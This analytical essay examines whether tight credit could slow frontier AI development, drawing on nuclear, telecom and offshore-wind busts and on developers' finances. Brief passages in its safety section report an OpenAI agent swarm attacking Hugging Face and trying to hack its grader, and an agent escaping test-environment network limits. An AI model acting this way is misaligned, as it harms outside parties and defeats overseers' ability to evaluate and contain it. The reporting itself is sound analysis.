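High inflation made this burden less serious than it looks, because utilities repaid their loans in dollars that were worth less. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* gives costs in constant dollars. A kilowatt of capacity cost about $700 at plants begun in 1966–67 and $3,100 at plants begun in 1974–75. Time-related costs, which include interest and the rising real prices of labour and materials, explain about 25% of the increase. The rest came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment.

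#### Safety rules and management

Plants needed more labour and materials partly because of safety rules. The Energy Information Administration found that, with other factors held constant, a plant begun one year later cost about 9% more before interest, and it attributed this mainly to the rules in force when work began. At that rate, the cost would roughly double over eight years, but the actual cost before interest nearly quadrupled, from $623 to $2,346 per kilowatt.

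This suggests that the rules in force at the start could explain about half of the proportional increase, but the estimate is rough because the 9% also includes the effects of anything else that changed steadily from year to year. The rest of the increase was associated with longer construction times, and the study could not separate the effects of new rules introduced during construction from those of bad management. Management clearly mattered, since utilities that ran their own construction projects built plants for about 35% less than those that hired outside managers.

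#### Slower electricity demand

Utilities had ordered reactors to meet growth in demand that never came. Regional forecasts of annual growth in peak demand fell from 6–10% in the mid-1970s to 2–4% by the early 1980s. Expensive reactors contributed to the decline, because utilities passed on their costs and customers used less electricity at higher prices.

*Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (GAO, 1980) lists weaker demand, difficulty raising money and slow regulation among five main causes of the cancellations and delays. Utilities gave similar reasons for the 100 reactors they cancelled, citing lower demand forecasts for about half, finance for 44 and changing regulation for 37. Most cancellations had several causes, and finance was the only reason given for just five. The reasons are hard to count separately because a utility that struggled to borrow would have welcomed a lower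 demand forecast that justified cancelling a plant.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, is a better test because it could still raise money. By early 1983, forecasts of demand had fallen so far that it too could not justify finishing at least four reactors. Weak demand was therefore enough to stop a reactor even when credit was available.

#### The Washington Public Power Supply System

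The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of publicly owned utilities, set out to build five reactors in the Pacific Northwest. Its estimate of their total cost rose from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, backed the bonds for the first three plants. Only the promises of 88 local utilities backed the bonds for plants 4 and 5, and those utilities owed nothing until the plants were finished or until 1988, unless the Supply System cancelled the plants first. In the meantime, the Supply System paid the interest on its old bonds by selling new ones.

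The SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) describes how lenders withdrew in stages. From 1979, the agency had to pay more interest than other high-yielding borrowers. Insurance companies bought fewer of its bonds, while trusts that sold mainly to individuals bought more. From early 1980, only one group of banks bid for each issue. In May 1981, the estimated cost of plants 4 and 5 reached almost $12 billion, up from an original $2.25 billion. The banks said they could sell more bonds only if the 88 utilities started paying half the interest, but the utilities refused.

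By then the agency had sold $2.25 billion of bonds for two plants that were 16% and 11% complete. It cancelled both in January 1982. In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that many of the utilities had lacked the authority to make their promises, and the agency defaulted on all the bonds.

Better credit might not have saved plants 4 and 5. The agency sold about $6.2 billion of bonds for plants 1, 2 and 3, which had a high rating because Bonneville backed them, but it completed only one of the three. It stopped work on plant 1 at 60% complete, after spending $2.1 billion, according to Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Planners had expected the region's electricity use to grow by 7% a year, but it grew by 4% a year in the 1970s, and the forecast for the following two decades was 2%. Lenders probably hastened the end of plants 4 and 5, which were unlikely to find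 customers at that cost.

The agency survived as Energy Northwest, which supplies more than 1.5 million customers, Martorelli (2022) reports. Elsewhere, utilities kept and ran the reactors they finished. By December 1988 the United States had 110 licensed reactors, which supplied about 20% of its electricity, according to GAO. Electricity customers and taxpayers bore most of the cost of the cancelled reactors. The next American reactors that a utility both ordered and finished were two at the Vogtle site in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024.

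### Telecom fibre from 2000 to 2003

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the telecom boom that began in 1997 to new technology and deregulation. Odlyzko estimates that companies spent about $100 billion on long-distance fibre in the United States. Much of that fibre duplicated their rivals' cable. Gerena describes companies in Washington, D.C. digging up streets to lay fibre beside cable a competitor had buried the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging trenches.

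The telecom bust began in 2000, when forecasts of demand proved badly wrong. The industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006). Network companies halved their capital investment as they tried to survive. The industry stabilised in 2004, but its spending did not return to its peak.

Telecom investment fell because investors had stopped believing that the networks would earn enough to repay them. General interest rates cannot explain the fall, since companies kept cutting investment while the Federal Reserve lowered its policy rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. Fraud came to light too late to start the bust. The telephone company WorldCom admitted its false accounts only in 2002.

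Bankruptcy often left the equipment in place and passed it to a new owner who paid far less than it cost to build. Investors put about $6 billion into Iridium, a satellite phone company, and after its bankruptcy the buyers paid $25 million for it, according to the reference site Caslon. An owner that has paid so little can charge low prices and still make money. This hurts rivals that still have to repay the full cost of their networks, but it keeps the technology in use.

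### Offshore wind from 2022 to 2024

Offshore wind developers often agree a price for their electricity years before they borrow the money and order the turbines. When interest rates and equipment costs rose in 2022 and 2023, many had already committed to prices that were now too low.

In July 2023 the Swedish company Vattenfall stopped work on Norfolk Boreas, a large British offshore wind project, saying that costs had risen by up to 40%. No offshore wind developer bid in Britain's subsidy auction that September, because the maximum price was too low. Two months later the Danish company Ørsted cancelled two projects off New Jersey with a combined capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts, blaming late deliveries from suppliers as well as interest rates.

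Britain went only one auction without new offshore wind contracts. The government raised the maximum price by about two-thirds, and developers won contracts again in 2024. The German company RWE had meanwhile bought Vattenfall's Norfolk projects. Demand for electricity remained, and lenders were willing to fund projects that could charge enough. American developers had a harder time, because the federal government halted new leases for offshore wind in January 2025.

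### How AI data centres compare

AI data centres take less time to build than reactors did, so interest has less time to accumulate. On the same assumptions as the nuclear example, $1 billion of construction at 10% interest costs $1.16 billion including interest over the roughly four years Hyperion takes to build, compared with $1.68 billion over eleven years. Demand also has less time to change before a data centre opens.

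Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than track, fibre or wind farms, which last for decades. This makes them less sensitive to interest rates, because most of the yearly cost is repayment of the original price:

yearly payment = loan × interest rate ÷ (1 − (1 + interest rate)^−years)

If the interest rate rises from 5% to 7%, the yearly payment rises by 21% on a loan repaid over 25 years, about the life of a wind farm. It rises by only 6% on a loan repaid over five years, about the life of a chip. Chip buyers should therefore tolerate higher rates better than wind developers did, as long as someone will still lend to them.

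The short life of AI chips matters much more if lenders refuse to lend. Suppose companies double their chip purchases every year until they buy 16 million in one year, and each chip lasts five years. They then have 31 million working chips (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). The table below shows how that stock changes if purchases fall by three-quarters, to 4 million a year. The last column shows Britain's railway network in the years after investment peaked in 1847.

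| Years after the peak | Working chips, in the example | British track in service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 million | 3,945 miles |
| 1 | 34 million | 5,345 miles |
| 2 | 36 million | 6,032 miles |
| 3 | 36 million | 6,621 miles |
| 4 | 32 million | 6,890 miles |
| 5 | 20 million | 7,336 miles |

Britain's railway network nearly doubled during the slump, because companies finished new lines and the old ones stayed in use. The stock of chips would also grow at first, because most chips are new when a boom ends. It would then drop by more than a third in the fifth year, when the chips from the boom's large final purchase wear out. Compute would fall less than the number of chips, because newer chips do more work and owners short of money would keep old ones running longer. But a five-year credit shortage could still shrink the supply of compute, although Britain's supply of track never shrank.

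AI companies' debts vary more than the railways' did. Like Britain's established railways, hyperscalers have other income and may keep building to protect their position against rivals. Neoclouds and Hyperion's financing vehicle depend mostly on debt and are more like the Northern Pacific, though Hyperion has a rich tenant and the Northern Pacific had mostly empty land. The lending squeeze of autumn 2026 affected these debt-dependent borrowers more than it affected hyperscalers.

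AI researchers could also keep learning if construction stopped, because they can test new training methods on chips they already have and can publish or copy software without a new data center. Reactor builders learned largely by building reactors. Utilities that managed their own projects built more cheaply as they gained experience, and they lost the chance to learn this way when orders ended. AI companies would still have to pay their researchers, though, and Noam records that telecom research withered when companies ran out of money.

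## Which AI developers can financial pressure reach?

Financial pressure reaches a company fastest when it has to borrow to keep spending. Few frontier developers do. Google pays for most of its spending from earnings, Anthropic and SpaceX sold shares on a record scale in 2026, and Chinese developers get money from parent companies, local investors and the state. Companies that build data centres for others depend most on lenders, and tight credit can reach the developers through them.

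### Hyperscalers

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all train their own models, and they could build a great deal without borrowing. Forecasters expect their spending in 2027 to exceed their operating cash by about $200 billion. If nobody would lend to them that year, they could still spend $520–540 billion, even if they had planned to spend no more than the $720–740 billion of 2026. That is well above the $380 billion that they and Oracle spent in 2025. They could also cover part of the gap from savings or by buying back fewer shares.

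### Developers that sell shares

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Investors bought $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each, and $91.6 billion of that went to Anthropic. Seven of its business partners, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, so the company received about $117.6 billion in total before fees. The widely reported figure of $81 billion leaves out the partners' purchase and the extra shares the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

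Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash before the offering, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the first public version of its prospectus. But an amended prospectus, summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. About $381 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year.

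cash = $131 billion + $117.6 billion ≈ $249 billion

bills covered = $70.7 billion for the first year + 1.5 years at $117 billion

Lenders have little influence over a company in Anthropic's financial position. Anthropic could pay for about two and a half years of committed compute with no revenue, ignoring salaries and other costs. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

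Customers can put financial pressure on Anthropic. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's compute bills are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected.

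Anthropic's new shareholders cannot easily impose conditions on it. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. The shares the seven partners bought carry no votes. Large backers can still write terms into their own agreements, but one such term rewards Anthropic for growing faster. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

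OpenAI is more exposed to financial pressure. In February it announced $110 billion of investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI, 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone*). But it cut the target for its autumn round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, citing the Financial Times). It had collected $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On 2 December, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the company had extended the round.

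The investors who hesitated were asked to value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, up from $730 billion before the February investment. OpenAI could probably have raised more at a lower price, an option that a borrower facing credit rationing lacks. But OpenAI needs a lot of money. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it sold shares to the public in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Its competitor Anthropic also pays it $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for capacity in two data-centre clusters. The agreement runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

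### Oracle and the neoclouds

Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI and depends more on debt than the other hyperscalers do. According to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), a Russian report, Oracle announced in November that it had all the money it needed for its current round of investment, partly from its suppliers. If so, tighter credit would affect only what Oracle builds after this round.

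CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, depends on a few other companies for revenue and loans. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, Schmedders notes, and investment funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle have lent it money for chips. One of its loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that CoreWeave borrows $6 billion, repays $1 billion a year for six years, and has a customer for the first four. When the customer leaves, CoreWeave still owes $2 billion on four-year-old chips and has to find someone else to rent them.

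In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until early 2032 in a $6.3 billion deal, according to Chicago Booth. This makes lenders more comfortable, but it also means that Nvidia, which sells CoreWeave its chips, now guarantees some of the demand for them.

### Chinese, Gulf and government money

Chinese developers have several sources of money that American lenders don't control. Alibaba pays for its Qwen models out of its shopping and cloud businesses, and in February 2025 it pledged at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early models. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised roughly $600 million each, about 0.5% of what Anthropic raised in November. The Chinese state also supports the industry, most visibly through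 a 344 billion yuan chip fund set up in 2024.

Gulf governments invest oil wealth in AI developers both in the United States and at home. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. American developers could turn to these funds if other investors withdraw. At home, Gulf governments support developers such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Saudi Arabia's Humain, neither of which has matched the leading American or Chinese models.

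Government AI programmes are still small compared with company spending. The €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres that the European Commission announced in February 2025 equals a few per cent of what four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 alone. But a government can borrow when companies cannot. If private money ran out, the United States or China might pay to keep its developers going for fear of falling behind the other.

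### The landlord's bank loan

A developer with plenty of cash can still lose compute if its landlord can't get a loan. TeraWulf, an American data-centre company, has leased about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus to Anthropic for twenty years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that compares company filings. TeraWulf has to deliver the campus before Anthropic pays rent.

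At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power supply for a campus of that size cost about $5.5 billion. Suppose banks would normally lend 70% of this against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. If a new capital requirement leads them to lend only 50%, TeraWulf has to raise another $1.1 billion elsewhere. If it can't, the campus opens late or not at all, and Anthropic has to do without the compute or rent it from someone else.

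Anthropic could also pay the missing $1.1 billion itself, using less than 1% of the money from its offering. Covering the gap for 10 gigawatts of such buildings would take about $27 billion, or 23% of that money. The indirect route therefore works slowly on a rich developer, because it drains cash first and delays construction only if the developer decides that the cash is more useful elsewhere.

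The drain could become large because borrowing lets a developer build much more than it could with its own money alone. At $41 billion per gigawatt, including chips, $117.6 billion of its own money pays for 2.9 gigawatts. If lenders cover 70% of the cost, the same amount is enough to build 9.6 gigawatts.

Some companies that build data centers for AI developers don't need to borrow. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that at least $276 billion of Anthropic's commitments are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Those companies can build with their own cash, so nearly a third of Anthropic's committed spending is well protected from bank regulation. Smaller builders depend on how lenders view the developer renting from them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues that the companies building for Anthropic care more about its credit rating than its share price.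 A better rating for Anthropic would make it easier for all of them to borrow.

### Why builders feel it first

A builder pays for land, equipment and labour long before it receives any rent, because its customer usually starts paying when the capacity is ready. Sean explains that Anthropic owes the three big cloud companies money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. If credit tightens halfway through construction, the builder has debts and no income from the site, while the customer has not yet paid anything for it.

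Builders also can't count on all the income in their headline contracts. Of the $895.4 billion of commitments listed in one version of the prospectus, $213.8 billion came with conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). A cautious bank will lend less against a contract that the tenant can end.

Developers feel the consequences later, when they have to replace missing capacity at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices "significantly" above those in its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This was one of two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in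 the third. Anthropic may have needed the extra compute because demand grew faster than it expected, so the spending shows how much short-notice compute costs but isn't evidence that construction was late.

### When suppliers and customers replace lenders

Chip makers want to keep selling chips, so they have a reason to provide money when lenders hesitate. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Broadcom's guarantee covers $29 billion of the $35 billion in debt that finances Anthropic's leased chips. Holders of the guaranteed part accepted an interest rate close to what Broadcom pays.

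Broadcom has gone further with a $42 billion arrangement for paying Anthropic's chip rent. Anthropic gives Broadcom notes, a form of debt, and the 9% interest is added to the balance instead of being paid in cash, so each $1 billion borrowed grows to $1.54 billion after five years. This is expensive, but it lets Anthropic use the chips now and pay much later without needing a bank loan.

Customers can do something similar by paying early. If a customer signs a $10 billion contract and pays 20% in advance, the builder needs to borrow $2 billion less. The customer has in effect made an interest-free loan, and may lose the money if the builder goes bankrupt.

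Bank capital requirements don't apply to the chip supplier Broadcom or to a developer that pays its landlord in advance. If a rule made bank loans scarcer, developers could therefore get more financing from suppliers instead of building fewer data centres. But Broadcom's support for developers still depends partly on lenders. In August it was in talks to raise more than $60 billion of debt for chips for Anthropic and others, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026).

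### Which instruments reach which developers

The table shows how much five American instruments could slow each group. "Strong" means the instrument could by itself delay compute the group is counting on. "Weak" means it would raise costs or the group could avoid it, and "none" means it would have no practical effect. The ratings are judgements based on where each group gets its money.

| Group | Policy rates | Bank capital rules | Private credit rules | Securities disclosure | Investors' conditions |
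|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Weak: interest is small beside their cash flow | Weak: they can sell bonds instead | Weak: they can own the sites themselves | Weak: clearer accounts might raise borrowing costs a little | Weak: they need little new money from shareholders |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | Weak: they have cash, though landlords may pass on interest | Weak: their cash can replace a landlord's loan | Weak: their cash can replace chip loans | Weak: they have already sold their shares | Weak: founders hold most of the votes |
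| OpenAI | Weak: its builders pay more and may pass it on | Strong: builders such as SB Energy still need most of their money | Strong: the same builders need funds when banks refuse | Weak: as a private company it has to publish little | Strong: it needs to keep selling shares |
| Oracle, neoclouds | Strong for neoclouds, some of which already pay over 11%; weak for Oracle | Strong: banks make many of the construction loans | Strong: funds lend against chips | Weak: lenders can already ask to see the contracts | Strong: lenders can write covenants into each loan |
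| Chinese developers | None: they raise most of their money at home | None: American banks hardly matter to them | None: for the same reason | Weak: Alibaba has a New York listing, but most have none | Weak: founders, parents or the state keep control |
| Gulf state-backed developers | Weak: local rates follow the Fed's, but the state can pay in cash | None: they need no American bank | None: they need no private lender | None: they have no American listing | None: the state is the investor |
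| Government programmes | Weak: public debt costs more, but politicians set the budget | None: taxes and public debt pay | None: for the same reason | None: they sell no shares | None: politicians set the conditions |

Among the leading developers, OpenAI has the most "strong" ratings because it and many of its builders still have to raise money. The two ratings for bank and private credit rules assume that regulators tighten both, since borrowers tend to move to private credit funds when rules apply only to banks. Financial pressure strong enough to delay OpenAI would leave Google largely free to continue, regardless of which company was more careful about safety.

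Foreign developers would also continue developing AI. An American rule that makes American lenders more cautious does not affect a Chinese developer funded by its parent company, nor would European rules affect a Gulf fund. In *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, the economist Gomes (2026) argues that investment that goes abroad while American interest rates are high may not return when they fall, because data centres, power supply and skilled workers attract more of the same.

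At home, financially stronger companies may buy weaker ones. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, when xAI was spending far more than it earned. Amazon holds notes that convert into Anthropic shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price, although its agreement with Anthropic limits its stake to 12%. If a developer or a neocloud ran out of money, a hyperscaler could buy its chips cheaply and hire its researchers. The failed company would stop training models, but the hyperscaler, which depends less on lenders, could use those chips and researchers to continue.

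## Would a slowdown that nobody planned make AI safer?

Tight credit could give researchers and lawmakers more time to prepare for dangerous AI. It could also take away money and staff that safety work depends on, and those losses would probably come first. A company can lay people off within weeks, but cancelling a data centre doesn't reduce the supply of compute until years later. An unplanned slowdown is therefore more likely to help if dangerous models are several years away than if they are months away.

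Hardly anyone defends a credit squeeze as safety policy. The best arguments for one come from people who want developers to slow down on purpose, and only some of their reasons apply to an unplanned slowdown.

### More time for research and law

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest case for more time in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on safety. Safety researchers learn how models deceive people or cheat on tests by studying models that can do these things. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because no model could do them well then, but today's models give researchers plenty to study.

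An incident in July 2026 helped convince him. Without being asked, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are models that act on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them.

Part of this argument applies to tight credit too. A company that can't afford to train a larger model still has its current ones, and researchers can keep studying them. But Amodei assumes that developers would spend the extra time on safety, and a lender who refuses them a loan can't make them do that.

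In August 2026, OpenAI deliberately stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its Astra model might be capable enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under the company's own rules. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after incidents of its own, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). A company that stopped training because it was short of money would be more likely to move engineers to products that bring in revenue instead.

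More time could also help lawmakers. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models before the law took effect in August 2024. If AI developed more slowly, laws would be less out of date when they took effect. In a downturn, AI companies would also have less money for lobbying, though they could argue more convincingly that new rules would lead to job losses.

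### Competition for less money

Developers may take risks because they are racing each other. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls the current race for customers and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Investors reward the company with the best model, so a developer that stops to run more tests can lose funding to one that doesn't. If investors had less to give, developers would gain less by rushing, and a careful developer's rivals would find it harder to buy the chips they need to overtake it.

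But a shortage of money could also push companies to release models before they finish safety testing. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a month and earns $1 billion, and a new model would bring in another $1 billion a month. A developer with $20 billion in the bank can hold the model back for three months of safety tests and still have $17 billion. One with $2 billion runs out of money after two months. Debt adds to the temptation to release early, because the owners of a nearly bankrupt company keep the gains if a gamble succeeds, while its lenders bear much of the loss if it fails.

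Airlines offer some evidence that poorer companies are less safe. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that American airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller airlines. But a crash hurts the airline's own business, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never used it. AI companies may therefore have less reason than airlines to stay careful when money is short.

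OpenAI's behaviour in autumn 2026 is evidence on the other side. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around the network restrictions on its test environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company still needed billions from investors, but it was far from bankrupt, and public alarm about the earlier attack had given it another reason to be careful.

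### A deal with China

Countries sometimes agree to limit weapons that they can't easily afford. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in 1922, partly because a building race would have strained their budgets. A shortage of money for AI might likewise make an international agreement on AI easier to reach, because each government would be giving up less.

A credit squeeze would help the United States and China reach a deal on AI only if both were short of money. Chinese developers raise most of their funds at home, so an American credit squeeze would slow American companies while their Chinese rivals caught up. Both countries would then have less reason to make a deal.

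Amodei used to think slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, an argument he made in January 2026, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. By September he was calling for coordination, first among democratic countries and then with authoritarian ones. He says the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Nobody could promise that about a credit squeeze.

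### Safety staff and their funding

Companies have cut safety and ethics teams during past layoffs. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, while it was cutting 10,000 jobs. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Microsoft was still investing billions in OpenAI, and it kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI. Twitter dismissed about half of its staff in November 2022, just after Elon Musk bought the company in a deal that left it with about $13 billion of debt. The layoffs included nearly everyone on the team that studied harm from Twitter's algorithms.

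These teams worked mostly on problems such as bias, and Musk might have cut Twitter's team even without the debt. Companies can also cut safety teams during a boom. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the compute the company had secured. So a downturn would put safety teams at risk, but we can't tell from these cases how much of its safety work a frontier developer would cut.

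Independent safety researchers depend on a few donors. The FTX Future Fund, which paid for AI safety work among other causes, collapsed in November 2022, nine months after it began, along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Open Philanthropy, another large funder, then paused most new grants for work on long-term risks while it reconsidered its budget. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose parent company had lost more than half of its market value that year.

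Some of the largest potential donors to AI safety now hold shares in AI developers. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring. Only part of this money is likely to go to safety, but that part will shrink if AI shares fall. For example, if a foundation gives away 5% of the value of its AI shares each year, and that value falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, its yearly grants fall from $500 million to $250 million.

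Safety research would also get cheaper, because laid-off researchers would accept lower pay and chips would cost less to rent. If costs fell by 30%, $250 million would buy as much as $357 million did before, so the foundation's grants would pay for 29% less work instead of 50% less. Donors who sold their shares before prices fell could fund more research than before. But a foundation that pays for safety research out of AI shares has the least to give when developers are also cutting their safety teams.

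### Whether people would still believe the warnings

Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, an essay written in the months after GPT-5's release in 2025, argues that people who warn about AI could lose credibility when a boom ends. Experts on frontier AI earned politicians' trust by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than most people expected, and they often cited huge investments as proof. If the investments fail, opponents will claim that the experts were wrong about the technology too. Officials keep notes from old meetings, so they can check whether an expert's story changes after the crash.

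Leicht expects laws against catastrophic risks to lose credibility too. Support for them is already weak, partly because many on the American right dislike regulation and many on the left doubt that AI will become so powerful. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay from an online forum, predicts that people would dismiss talk of AI risk as "puffery" that companies used to raise their share prices. It also predicts that fewer talented young people would join the field.

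Leicht himself replies that a crash would not make the technology go away. Companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years' compute, so governments will need good AI policy anyway. He suggests that a small crash might even help if it led politicians to pay less attention to new products and more to the unreleased models that developers use internally. He advises experts to stay quiet for a while after a crash, because explaining what they really predicted would only remind people of their earlier optimism.

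The credibility problem is probably smaller now than when Leicht wrote. Warnings about AI used to rest mostly on forecasts, but by 2026 experts could point to attacks that AI agents had carried out. OpenAI and Anthropic also continued the discussion by publishing new ideas for limiting AI after Nasdaq shares lost $2.5 trillion in November. A one-day fall is a weak test, though, because the companies' models were still improving and their customers were still spending.

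Governments might also respond to a slump by trying to speed AI up. They could relax safety rules or approve data centres faster, much as Britain raised the price it offered wind developers after a failed auction. A government worried about China would be especially likely to do this. Leicht expects a crash to push politics the other way, because it would encourage environmentalists, unions and copyright holders who lost earlier arguments over AI. Neither response would necessarily make AI safer. Blocking a data centre because it uses too much water, for example, would not change how a developer tests its models.

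### Catching up when money returns

A slowdown might only postpone progress, which would then arrive all at once. Researchers can keep improving their training methods while money is short, and developers can apply those methods to many more chips when funding returns. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic has raised a similar concern about deliberate limits, since developers could use the time to find better ways to train models.

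In the earlier example, a developer's effective compute grows sixfold a year, twofold from more chips and threefold from better methods. The table shows what happens in the third year if the developer can't buy any more chips for two years but its methods keep improving. It compares buying all the missed chips with buying only enough to have half as many as it would have had.

| | Effective compute after 2 years | After 3 years | Growth in the third year |
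|---|---|---|---|
| No slump | 36 | 216 | 6-fold |
| Slump, then full catch-up | 9 | 216 | 24-fold |
| Slump, then half the chips | 9 | 108 | 12-fold |

If the developer catches up fully, it ends up where it would have been, but safety researchers have to deal with a 24-fold increase in one year. With half the chips, it is less than five months behind and still grows twice as fast as normal that year.

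Methods might not improve so steadily, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and may lose their jobs in a slump. But a developer can get far without much improvement in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages.

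Buying eight times as many chips in one year would also be difficult. Chip makers may have cut production during the slump, and new campuses take years to build. Telecom spending and reactor orders did not recover quickly after their slumps. A full catch-up is therefore a risk rather than the expected outcome.

Unused chips would allow a faster recovery, but they are more likely to pile up after a fall in demand than after a fall in lending. Without customers, chips would stand idle, as much of the fibre did after the telecom boom. If only lending dried up, customers would keep using the existing chips. In September 2026, OpenAI had so little spare capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

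Failed companies could leave unfinished data centres behind. One commenter on the forum essay expects a survivor such as Google to hire the best researchers and take over the nearly finished sites. Such a company could recover faster than the industry as a whole, without borrowing much.

### How a pause would differ

A pause can prevent a sudden jump by setting conditions for what happens when it ends. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed such conditions in November and December 2026, although neither asked for a complete halt to AI development.

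OpenAI's chief scientist began with a way of measuring progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. His scores use its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Each p is the probability that the model gave the piece of text that actually came next. A lower score is better. If the model always gave that piece a probability of 50%, its score would be about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

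Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" to appear at scores of about 0.68–0.7. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he suggests that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Before crossing it, they would have to reach a specific goal, such as a way to monitor models that replaces today's method of reading their written reasoning.

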